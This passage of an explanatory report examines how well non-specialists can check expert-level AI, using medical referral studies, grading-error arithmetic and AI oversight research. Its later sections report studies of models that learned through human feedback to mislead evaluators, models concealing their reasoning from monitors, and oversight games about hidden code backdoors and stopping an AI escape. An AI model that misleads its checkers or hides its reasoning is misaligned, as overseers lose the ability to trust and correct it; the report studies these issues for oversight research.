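*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using subject experts and AI models. The audit confirmed 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Not every revised question had a wrong answer, because the audit also checked explanations and notation. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the corrections, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Some of this gain could come from using AI models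 in the audit, if they biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

Errors in the answer key make even a careful grader reject right answers, which raises f. Suppose 16% of the reference answers are wrong and an AI never repeats the key's mistakes. Then s is 1, f is 0.16 and M is 0.84 × A. An AI that is truly right 90% of the time would score 76%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 80%. Both scores are far too low, but they still differ by about four points, close to the true difference of five. The grader with an s of 0.40 and an f of 0.10 instead gave scores close to the true accuracies but hid most of the difference between them.

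The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. A model could score higher on it than on the original exam without having improved, because both the answer key and the selection of questions have changed.

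## Dividing the check among specialists

Doctors normally refer cases beyond their knowledge to someone who knows more. A family doctor could likewise pass an AI's doubtful plans to a specialist. But the doctor has to notice which plans are doubtful, and the heart patient's vasodilator may not look doubtful.

### Knowing when to refer

Doctors' confidence is only a weak signal of when they are wrong. In 2013, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists two easier and two harder written cases. The internists got 55% of the easier diagnoses right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They wanted to look things up more often in the harder cases. But they generally did not ask for more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article about the study.

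Dentists and dental students showed a similar pattern in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. Across seven cases, their accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%, while their average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10.

Confidence may be a weaker guide to accuracy in people who know less about a field. In *Periodontal precision*, a pilot study of gum disease diagnosis, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for gum specialists, 0.28 for general dentists and 0.16 for students. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, but if they are real, generalists' confidence may also be a weaker guide than specialists' when they oversee AI.

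Referral works only if doctors ask for help more often when they are wrong than when they are right. The hospital trainees in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* wanted extra resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right. That gives a d′ of only about 0.2, and the difference was not statistically significant. The breast pathologists described earlier did better, with a d′ of about 0.6 for requests for a second opinion.

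Referral decisions look slightly better than that. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues, 2018) tested 216 family doctors in England on 44 written cases of possible lung cancer. Half of the patients had an estimated risk high enough to need urgent referral under national guidelines. The doctors urgently referred 46.4% of those patients and correctly chose not to urgently refer 77.2% of the others. Their average d′ was 0.77, and the most experienced doctors had the lowest d′.

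Three of the five patients whom doctors missed most often were breathless. Doctors suspected a chronic lung disease in 75% of the misses involving these three patients and mentioned cancer in only 11%. They seem to have stopped looking once they had an ordinary explanation, and the same could happen when the heart patient has high blood pressure.

These figures may understate how well doctors refer in practice. Each case listed at most two symptoms, and some of the "missed" patients still got a routine referral. This study and its follow-up, *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, also counted a decision as correct when it followed the guideline, whether or not the patient had cancer.

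### What referral does to the remaining error

Suppose a generalist sorts AI plans as well as those doctors sorted patients, sending on 46.4% of the wrong plans and 22.8% of the right ones. The generalist approves the rest unchanged, and a specialist settles the plans that were sent on and is wrong in 10% of them. For 1,000 plans, the results are:

| AI's error rate | Plans sent to a specialist | Wrong plans never sent | Specialist's errors | Error rate after the check |
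|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 299 | 161 | 30 | 19.1% |
| 10% | 252 | 54 | 25 | 7.9% |
| 2% | 233 | 11 | 23 | 3.4% |

Referral is much safer than letting the generalist overrule the AI, which raised the error rate from 10% to 24.5% with the values assumed earlier. But it takes about 12 specialist reviews to remove one error when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. When the AI is wrong 2% of the time, referral helps only if the specialist errs in fewer than 4% of the cases referred. The example also assumes that doctors can spot a bad AI plan as well as they can spot a patient at risk of lung cancer, and nobody seems to have measured whether they can.

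Telling generalists to refer more readily would catch more errors, but it would also send many more patients to specialists. An analysis of about 5,500 English practices estimated that if all of them referred as readily as the top fifth, urgent referrals would rise by 36.9% and the number of cancers found that way by 3.3%. In the lung cancer study, doctors from practices whose urgent referrals more often turned out to be cancer were more reluctant to refer, but no better at telling the patients apart.

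A hospital would also struggle to pick out doctors who are good at referring in general. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of different cancers with the same 165 doctors. Doctors who referred readily for one cancer tended to do so for the other, but skill at choosing the right patients for one did not predict skill at choosing them for the other.

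Their own experiment tested whether an algorithm changes these habits. Two hundred doctors judged nine patients with possible bowel cancer, then saw a computed risk for each patient and could revise their decision. They left it unchanged 75% of the time. The strongest predictor of whether a doctor referred was how much that doctor thought patients gain from referral, and the algorithm did not significantly weaken this influence. Attaching a risk score to each AI plan might therefore change generalists' referrals less than a hospital hopes.

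Trust in the AI can also keep cases from reaching specialists. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports that physicians who had to judge whether an AI's lists of possible diagnoses were right overestimated its accuracy by about 30%. Making that judgement did not improve their own diagnoses.

### Specialists outside their own field

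Even when a case is referred, it can go to the wrong specialist. *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003) reports an experiment in which 32 physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine each talked through four patient cases. They came up with more possible diagnoses from their own field than from others, and thought those diagnoses more probable. The paper describes this as specialists trying to "pull" cases toward their specialty.

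The experiment was small, and the habit is partly rational. Most of a cardiologist's patients were referred by a doctor who suspected heart disease, so heart disease is more common among them. But the cardiologist's expectations become misleading when the cases come from another source, such as an AI that drafts plans for everyone who contacts a clinic.

Specialists may even do worse than generalists on such cases. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, a commentary in an Australian medical journal, cites evidence that specialists working outside their area diagnose less efficiently and give lower-quality care than generalists, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. It also points out that early symptoms are often vague, so the doctor has to consider diseases of several organs at once, which family doctors do every day.

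Doctors also disagree about who should take a case. *Education Research*, a study of consultation requests to neurology trainees, suggests that physicians come to see their own field's knowledge as common sense while becoming less familiar with other fields. They then regard some requests as too basic to need their help and other problems as too obscure to be their job, which could leave cases that no field will take. Researchers have not properly tested this hypothesis in medicine.

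Specialists' tendency to favor diagnoses in their own field makes it harder to use them to check an AI. If an AI diagnoses a heart disease, a cardiologist is the obvious person to check the diagnosis, but may also be the doctor most inclined to believe it. If the AI misses a heart disease and diagnoses a lung disease instead, the plan goes to a lung specialist, who may be just as inclined to believe that diagnosis, and no cardiologist sees it.

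### Asking each specialist a single question

Yin and colleagues propose a method that requires much less of each specialist. Each one only has to say whether the answer to a question lies in their own field, and nobody has to know the answer itself. A cardiologist, for example, can say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is.

The method works on multiple-choice questions with K options, where each option belongs to one specialist:

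1. For each question, pick one of the K specialists at random.
2. Ask, "Is the answer your option?"
3. If the specialist says yes, record the option as the right answer (a full label).
4. If the specialist says no, record it as a rejected option. Yin and colleagues call this a complementary label.
5. Compare the AI's answers with both kinds of label.

An AI that avoids a rejected option has not necessarily got the question right, so its score needs a correction. Let A be the AI's true accuracy and q the share of rejected options that it avoided. When the AI is right, it always avoids the rejected option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. Because the specialist was picked at random, the rejected option is equally likely to be any of those, so the AI avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Together these give

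q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives the estimate

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and an AI that avoids 95% of rejected options, A is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 0.85.

A rejection carries less information than a full label, so the developer needs more of them. To make the estimate equally precise, the number of rejections for each full label has to be

1 + (K − 2)/A

which is about 3.4 in this example. A developer who would otherwise need 300 full labels needs about 1,000 rejections. In practice some of the specialists will say yes. If 1,000 questions each go to one random specialist, about 250 produce a full label and 750 a rejection. Combining the two, with more weight on the more precise estimate, is worth about 470 full labels.

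To score a single AI with fewer questions, the developer could ask only the specialist whose option the AI chose. That specialist's yes or no would show whether the AI was right, so one question would be as useful as a full label. But labels from the random method can score any number of AI systems, including later ones, and with that method the AI's choice can't influence the specialists' answers.

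### How well the method worked

Yin and colleagues first tested the formula on exam questions with known answers. They used 300 rejections on four-option questions from the US medical licensing exam to estimate the accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, at 92.7%. Its accuracy on the whole set was also 92.7%, although an estimate from so few rejections would typically be off by 2 or 3 points.

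They then chose two tasks that resemble work divided among specialists. In one, the AI sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease. In the other, it sorted Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries, as if each industry had its own analyst. The figures in brackets are the typical error of each estimate, in percentage points.

| Task | Full labels only | Rejections only | Both combined |
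|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |
| Financial reports, 496 | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| Financial reports, 3,269 | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |

The method did well on the medical abstracts and badly on the smaller set of financial reports, even though both had K − 1 rejections for every full label. The formula accounts for the difference, since it takes roughly 65 to 70 rejections to match one full label when there are 16 options and the AI is right about a fifth of the time. So the method suits questions with few options and an AI that is usually right.

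Rejections can also guide training. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidate designs in an automated search for better AI workflows. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and the medical abstracts. For each search, the researchers reported only the better result from two scoring methods, which may slightly overstate the gains.

No specialist took part in any of these experiments. The researchers generated the rejections from the known answers, so every rejection was correct. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence of how the method would work with real doctors.

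### When specialists answer wrongly

The correction multiplies any error in q by K − 1. With four options, a q of 0.94 instead of 0.95 lowers the estimated accuracy from 85% to 82%.

Specialists who overlook diseases in their own field could cause much larger errors. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, and specialists fail to recognise the right answer in 10% of the cases where it is their option. Out of 1,000 questions, specialists would correctly reject 750 options and wrongly reject 25. The AI would avoid about 712 of the 750 but only about 4 of the 25, because it would usually choose the right answer that the specialist rejected. Its q would fall to 0.924 and its estimated accuracy to 77%.

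A 10% miss rate is not pessimistic, since even experienced dermatologists with a dermatoscope missed 14% of melanomas.

Specialists drawn toward their own field can make the opposite mistake and claim a case that belongs elsewhere. If they wrongly accept 5% of the options they should reject, about 38 of the 288 full labels (13%) will be wrong. Wrong claims can also hide the AI's errors. If the AI and the cardiologists both mistake the same lung disease for a heart disease, the cardiologists will never reject those answers, and the AI will get credit for them.

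Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that their fields overlap. They point to existing variants of the method for these cases. A developer could also measure the specialists' mistakes on questions with known answers and correct for them, as with the graders' s and f, but this would require some full labels, which the method is meant to avoid.

A more basic limit is that someone has to frame the task as a choice between options from different fields. This can work for a diagnosis, and Yin and colleagues suggest it could also work for debugging software, where each engineer can say that the fault isn't in their component. It is much harder for a treatment plan like the heart patient's. The option "stop the vasodilator" doesn't belong to any one specialty, and a cardiologist can confirm that the patient has heart disease without checking the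 drug.

The method is also a form of grading, so it doesn't tell the family doctor whether to sign today's plan.

### Rules that require a competent reviewer

Some laws are already designed to match reviewers to cases, mostly where insurers decide whether to pay for care. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) covers insurers that use AI to review doctors' requests for treatment. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a legal guide. The AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may do so, after considering the patient's history and the requesting doctor's recommendation. A health plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime.

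The wording requires competence but not a particular specialty, and it sets no test for competence. An insurer could argue that any experienced physician is competent to judge a blood pressure drug, and for most patients that would be true. Older parts of the same statute restrict who may deny or modify a request but let other staff approve one. That protects patients from losing care they need, but those staff could approve the heart patient's vasodilator without a competent reviewer seeing the request.

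Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, has a stricter rule for some appeals. When someone asks one of its quality review organisations to reconsider a denial, the reviewer must be a specialist in the type of service concerned and must not have made the original decision. *Qualifications of a reconsideration reviewer* (1985), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows an exception where finding a specialist would compromise the "effectiveness or efficiency" of the review. The rule was still in place in February 2026. The exception is understandable, but it is most likely to apply to rare diseases, where specialists are hardest to find and a generalist is most likely to be wrong.

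Medicare also splits one kind of review between two professions. When these organisations check a hospital's bill, the Code of Federal Regulations requires physicians to decide whether the diagnoses and procedures are right, and people trained in coding to review the technical codes.

The rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, now require a closer match between a reviewer's expertise and the care under review. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations required a reviewer with "sufficient medical and other expertise" before a plan could refuse care as unnecessary. Under a revision the government finalised in 2023, the reviewer must have expertise in the field of medicine appropriate to the service.

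The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, in insurance and many other fields, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. "Necessary competence" could mean knowing how the AI system works and where it fails, knowing the subject, or both. Family doctors trained to use an AI safely might still be unable to judge a plan for a rare heart disease. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

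There is little direct evidence that matched reviewers make better decisions under any of these rules. The best indirect evidence is the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists did better than other doctors. The HealthBench analysis found no benefit from matching, but it was a weak test. A fairly simple trial could settle the question by randomly assigning the same insurance appeals or AI plans to matched and unmatched reviewers, then comparing their decisions with what later happened to the patients.

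### Time, delay and cases that cross fields

The most obvious drawback is the specialist time this takes. In the example above, about a quarter of all plans went to a specialist, and that share barely fell as the AI improved, because most of those plans were already right. For the heart patient's disease, more than half of US states have no specialised centre to send plans to.

Waiting can also do harm. A patient with atrial fibrillation who isn't yet on a blood thinner can have a stroke while the plan awaits review. California's insurance reviews, like the Dutch electronic consultations, can take up to five working days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. An insurer that needs an expert reviewer may take longer, but must tell the patient and the doctor in writing which expert it is consulting and when it expects to decide.

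Cases that cross fields are harder to fix with money or deadlines. The heart patient's plan deals with blood pressure, heart rhythm and a disease of the heart muscle. If each specialist read only the part in their own field, a blood pressure specialist could reasonably approve the vasodilator and a rhythm specialist could approve the blood thinner. The dangerous error is in the combination, so at least one person has to read the whole plan and know how the parts affect each other. Most patients don't have a subspecialist who does this, so the job falls to the family doctor.

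## Where AI oversight differs from medicine

The third premise is that a person overseeing expert-level AI is in the same position as a generalist assessing a specialist's work. A family doctor lacks the same knowledge whether a subspecialist or an AI wrote the heart patient's plan. But AI is trained differently from doctors, produces far more work, and may eventually outperform any specialist. It will also answer any number of questions, and in a few fields a computer can check its work. Some of these differences make the medical estimates of s and f too optimistic for AI oversight, and others make them too pessimistic.

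### Answers trained to win approval

Developers train many AI models to give answers that human raters approve of, whereas cardiologists don't learn cardiology by finding out which treatment plans family doctors will approve. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, training can reward the model for making it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups judged work from before and after the models were trained on human feedback, without knowing which was which. The training raised the share of work they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely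 changed how often the models were right.

The evaluators also caught fewer of the wrong answers. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, which gives three comparisons.

| Task and training signal | s before training | s after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Programs, two easy tests per problem | 0.70 | 0.52 |

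The trained model had learned to pass simple tests like the ones the programmers wrote, and some of its wrong programs passed every test they wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the drop, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The question-answering model had become better at inventing convincing evidence.

In these experiments s fell by 0.18 to 0.24, more than the 0.15 gap between the working values for specialists and generalists. So a specialist checking a model trained this way might catch fewer errors than a generalist checking a model that wasn't. Evaluators should also accept more of a persuasive model's right answers, which would lower f, but their overall error rate still rose by 7 to 16 points.

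Both models were tiny by current standards, and the readers were short of time rather than expertise. The models misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded them for being right instead. The problem should therefore be smaller for mathematics and code, where developers can often reward right answers directly, and larger for treatment plans, where they may have only people's opinions to train on.

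A model may become more persuasive without this kind of training. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Khan and colleagues in which an AI adviser argued for an assigned answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

### Errors unlike a colleague's

A doctor who supervises colleagues learns which mistakes to expect from them, but an AI can make mistakes that few colleagues would, such as reporting a symptom the patient never mentioned. How hard these mistakes are to catch depends on what the checker can compare the answer with. The physicians who edited AMIE's notes consistently fixed invented details because they had the transcript. They would find it much harder to spot an invented detail about a rare disease.

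Unfamiliar errors can even help the checker. In the dermatology experiment, physicians working alone were wrong on 48% of the questions the AI got wrong and 27% of those it got right, so the AI's mistakes were concentrated on questions the physicians also found harder. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study in which people checked factual statements written by AI, found less overlap. People working alone were wrong on 38.5% of the statements that an AI fact-checker misjudged and 28.7% of those it judged correctly. The AI had low confidence on all of these statements, so the overlap may differ elsewhere. But if AI errors overlap less with people's than one doctor's do with another's, the medical data will understate s.

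Checkers may also see less of an AI's reasoning than of a doctor's. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked to, can better control what their written reasoning shows. A doctor who asks a colleague why they chose a drug will usually get the real reason, but an AI's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

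It isn't clear how much this matters for checking a single plan. The family doctor mainly needs to know whether the guideline supports the blood thinner, and can find that out without knowing how the AI chose it. Written reasoning matters more for finding out whether a model is hiding something. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, includes in oversight both audits for worrying tendencies before release and investigations after an incident. We can learn almost nothing about those tasks from the medical data, because researchers who compare doctors assume that the mistakes are honest.

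### When the AI outperforms the specialist

Medical studies of generalists rely on someone who knows more, usually a specialist, to say what the right answer was. Two papers that *Nature* published on 17 June 2026 show how close AI has come to the point where no one knows enough to judge its answers this way.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and made a diagnosis. The cases came from records of real emergency patients with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the same cases in the same system. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group made up mostly of doctors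 in training.

Some of MIRA's lead may come from having more information rather than more skill. It requested 51.1% of the blood values in the original records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. The correct answer was the hospital's discharge diagnosis, and Ferber and colleagues warn that comparison with a single recorded label can misrepresent performance.

The other paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), compared a newer version of AMIE with 21 primary care physicians. Patient actors played 100 invented cases over three visits each, and panels of three specialists rated the treatment plans without knowing who had written them. The panels judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit, and the physicians' in 72%. At the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%.

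Both comparisons had a human standard, the hospital's diagnosis in one and the specialists' opinion in the other. AMIE was compared with generalists, so the specialists could plausibly judge both sides. If an AI became clearly better than the specialists, they would mark some of its best answers wrong. This would raise the measured f, and the specialists' verdicts alone would no longer be enough to measure s.

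Referral would become less useful too, since it helps an already accurate AI only if the specialist hardly ever errs on the plans referred.

Doctors can check a plan against evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, such as a biopsy or what later happens to the patient. Programmers can test software by running it. But someone who oversees an AI's ten-year research strategy may have to wait most of the ten years for comparable evidence.

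### Too many answers to check

A family doctor can read every plan for their own patients, but nobody can read everything a widely used AI writes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people checked 13 to 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, checking a million sentences would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work.

Suppose people check only a share c of the answers, chosen at random. The error that remains is then

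E = p − c × [ps − (1 − p)f]

The expression in square brackets is how much checking every answer would reduce the error rate. For a specialist at the working values and an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, it is 4.5 percentage points. Checking one answer in a hundred would lower the error rate by less than 0.05 points. When the volume of answers is so high that only a small fraction can be checked, checking has little effect on the error rate, whether it helps or harms.

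Selecting answers to check at random wastes most of the effort. AI has an advantage over a colleague here because its developers can run it on the same question many times and see whether it gives the same answer. Google DeepMind's researchers ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They had people check the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest.

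Those 280 sentences were 15% of the total but contained about 47% of the AI's errors. Flagging them separates wrong verdicts from right ones with a d′ of about 1.2. The English family doctors who decided which patients to refer for possible lung cancer had a d′ of 0.77. The tasks are very different, but the comparison suggests that a hospital could use an AI's consistency to identify plans that need a second look more accurately than it could by relying on a generalist's own doubts.

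| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences | 89.3% |
| Same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The last arrangement removed nearly a third of the AI's errors. This fits the break-even condition, since the AI was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences that people judged, far more often than on the whole set. The result may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences. The arrangement also depends on the AI's errors varying from run to run. If the AI recommended the vasodilator every time, its confidence would be high and nobody would check the plan.

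### Asking questions and looking things up

A checker can question an AI about one plan for an hour, which few specialists would tolerate. The checker can ask the AI for its evidence, ask it to argue the opposite case, or reword a question to see whether the answers conflict. These options should make s higher than it is when a doctor reads a colleague's note.

Evidence helps less when the checker lacks background knowledge. Liévin and colleagues gave primary care physicians multiple-choice questions about drugs, with and without the official drug information. The information raised their accuracy from 46.6% to 67.4% on the easier questions, but only from 41.5% to 47.8% on the harder ones. Evidence seems to help most with questions that a generalist was already close to answering.

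The benefit can also disappear as checkers improve. When the fact-checking study later drew on the same pool of people again, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's evidence no longer helped, and showing its full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Practice therefore closed part of the gap, which is good for oversight, but a hospital would have to keep testing whether its tools still helped.

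### When a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, a checker may not need to follow the answer. Suppose an AI writes a 10-million-line proof of a famous conjecture. Someone who read one line a second without stopping would need almost four months to finish it.

If the AI writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, nobody has to read the proof. To accept it, a person needs to know that the statement it proves is the conjecture and that it assumes nothing it shouldn't, but they don't need to understand why the conjecture is true.

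For such a proof, s is close to 1 and f is close to 0 whoever checks it, so the gap between specialists and generalists hardly matters. The remaining risk is that the computer has checked the wrong statement. That is unlikely for a short, famous conjecture that mathematicians have studied for decades. The risk would be greater for a claim like "this software is safe", which people would first have to define.

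Partial checks are much weaker than proofs. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run the code and write their own tests, but an average of 34 tests per problem showed that some programs they had approved were wrong. Medicine has only partial checks. Software could warn a doctor whenever a plan combines a vasodilator with obstructive heart disease, which would protect the heart patient even if the doctor knew nothing about the disease. But the warning works only if someone has written that rule and recorded the diagnosis correctly, and no program can prove that the rest of the plan is right.

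### Non-experts supervising a model

Researchers have also tested non-expert oversight directly, outside medicine. The usual design is sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises a model and an expert judges the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 for models that know enough to do a task but may not do what the person wants. A good supervision method should bring the non-expert's results close to what an expert supervisor could have achieved. The trial by O'Sullivan and colleagues has nearly the same structure.

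In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, an early benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would have given 25%. This 31-point gap between experts and non-experts is larger than the 10 to 20 points estimated for hard medical cases, partly because Rein and colleagues kept questions that non-experts tended to get wrong.

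Early tests of oversight methods were encouraging. Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. In debate experiments in 2023 and 2024, judges did better when two advisers argued for opposite answers than when they heard a single adviser. But the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would have been right only half the time. It would be harder for debate to improve on trusting a real AI that is usually right.

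Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found a less impressive explanation for the result. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. In the notation used for doctors, their success came from a high u, the share of questions the AI got wrong that the checker could have answered correctly alone, and that advantage shrinks as models learn what their users know.

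Their own first experiment removed most of it by choosing subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after questioning an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

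Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which was still below the model's 75%. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so s was about 0.38. Their 71% overall accuracy implies that f was about 0.18.

| Checkers | Task | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors outside their field | Chest X-rays | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Laypeople who questioned a model | Law, medicine and Lojban | 0.38 | 0.18 |
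| Laypeople shown the AI's evidence | Low-confidence factual statements | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Working values for generalists | Hard medical cases | 0.35 | 0.20 |

With the generalist's working values and an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, the formula predicts that 31% of answers will be wrong after the check, and the participants got 29% wrong. This is closer than we should expect from such different experiments, and some of the agreement is luck. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one beforehand, and without those cases s would be about 0.3. Participants could also be right by guessing, since there were only two options.

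The third row, from *Human-AI Complementarity*, has a much higher s. The people in that study checked everyday factual claims that they could look up, and they saw search results and quotations but not the AI's verdict. With their s and f, checking would improve an AI's answers if more than about 24% were wrong, close to the 23% for specialists at the working values. When checkers can understand the evidence, they seem to perform more like specialists than generalists.

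In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. A similar one-round debate in the fact-checking study made no significant difference, either when the AI was right or when it was wrong.

More time did not solve the problem either. In the second experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions in the same four subjects, spending about 20 minutes on online research per question. For each question, everyone saw an answer and explanation by GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time, and half also saw its suggestions for what to research. People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74% of the time.

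Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who finds that three of an AI's four claims are true may trust its conclusion more, even if the fourth is the one that matters. Similarly, a doctor who confirms that the blood thinner in the heart patient's plan is right may become too confident about the vasodilator.

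Ten other people did the research without AI and were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied about twice as much as the others', and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but this suggests that seeing the AI's answers moved both good and bad researchers towards the AI's level of accuracy, which is consistent with the medical results on automation bias.

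Zhou and colleagues report a more optimistic result with a system that lets users guide an AI through planning a website. The system splits the plan into small decisions and asks the user to choose between or rank options, or to reply "don't know" or "don't care". It adapts later questions to earlier answers. With GPT-5, the final plan met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The widely quoted 54% improvement is a relative gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 36% to 55%. Google's own coding tool reached 46% without asking any questions.

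In the main experiments, one AI model simulated the users and another judged the plans. More importantly, the method draws out what users want, which they may know better than any expert. The heart patient can say whether avoiding a stroke matters more than avoiding bleeding, but a series of simple choices would not reveal that the vasodilator is dangerous unless the AI already knew to raise it. The result therefore doesn't provide a value for s or f.

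### Oversight as the gap in capability grows

The medical evidence covers one fairly narrow gap, between doctors who went through the same basic training. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure what happens over wider gaps. They had AI models play games in which one side, the overseer, tries to stop the other from getting away with something. They rated each model with Elo scores, the system that chess uses. If the overseer's score in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

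1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then estimated how skill in each game rises with a model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

This let them predict how well a weaker model would oversee one that is 400 points ahead in general ability. The predictions account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model helps make a slightly stronger one trustworthy, and that one then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if three stages each work 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

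| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest predicted success only because a judge would succeed half the time by guessing. In all four games, predicted success falls further as the gap widens.

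The results of these games agree in direction with the medical figures, since the radiologists caught more wrong diagnoses than doctors who knew less about X-rays. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because the opponents in the games were trying to win, whereas a mistaken treatment plan isn't an attempt to fool anyone. The success rates also aren't values of s. In Backdoor Code, the overseer wins whenever the other model fails to write a working flaw. When writing the flaws, stronger models won more often because more of their flaws worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice.

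The Elo formula allows a rough comparison of the gaps in medicine and AI. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A specialist who gets 90% of hard cases right has odds of 9 to 1, and a generalist who gets 75% right has odds of 3 to 1. If we treat the cases as opponents, the specialist is about 190 points ahead. A specialist 400 points ahead of the same generalist would be right 97% of the time. Ratings from chatbot votes and ratings from medical cases are on different scales, so this shows only that a 400-point gap may be much larger than the gaps the medical studies measured.

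One encouraging result from debate was that stronger judges did better, while debaters did not become harder to judge as they got stronger. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers themselves. If so, they were solving the questions rather than checking the arguments, and their advantage would disappear on questions that only the debaters could answer.
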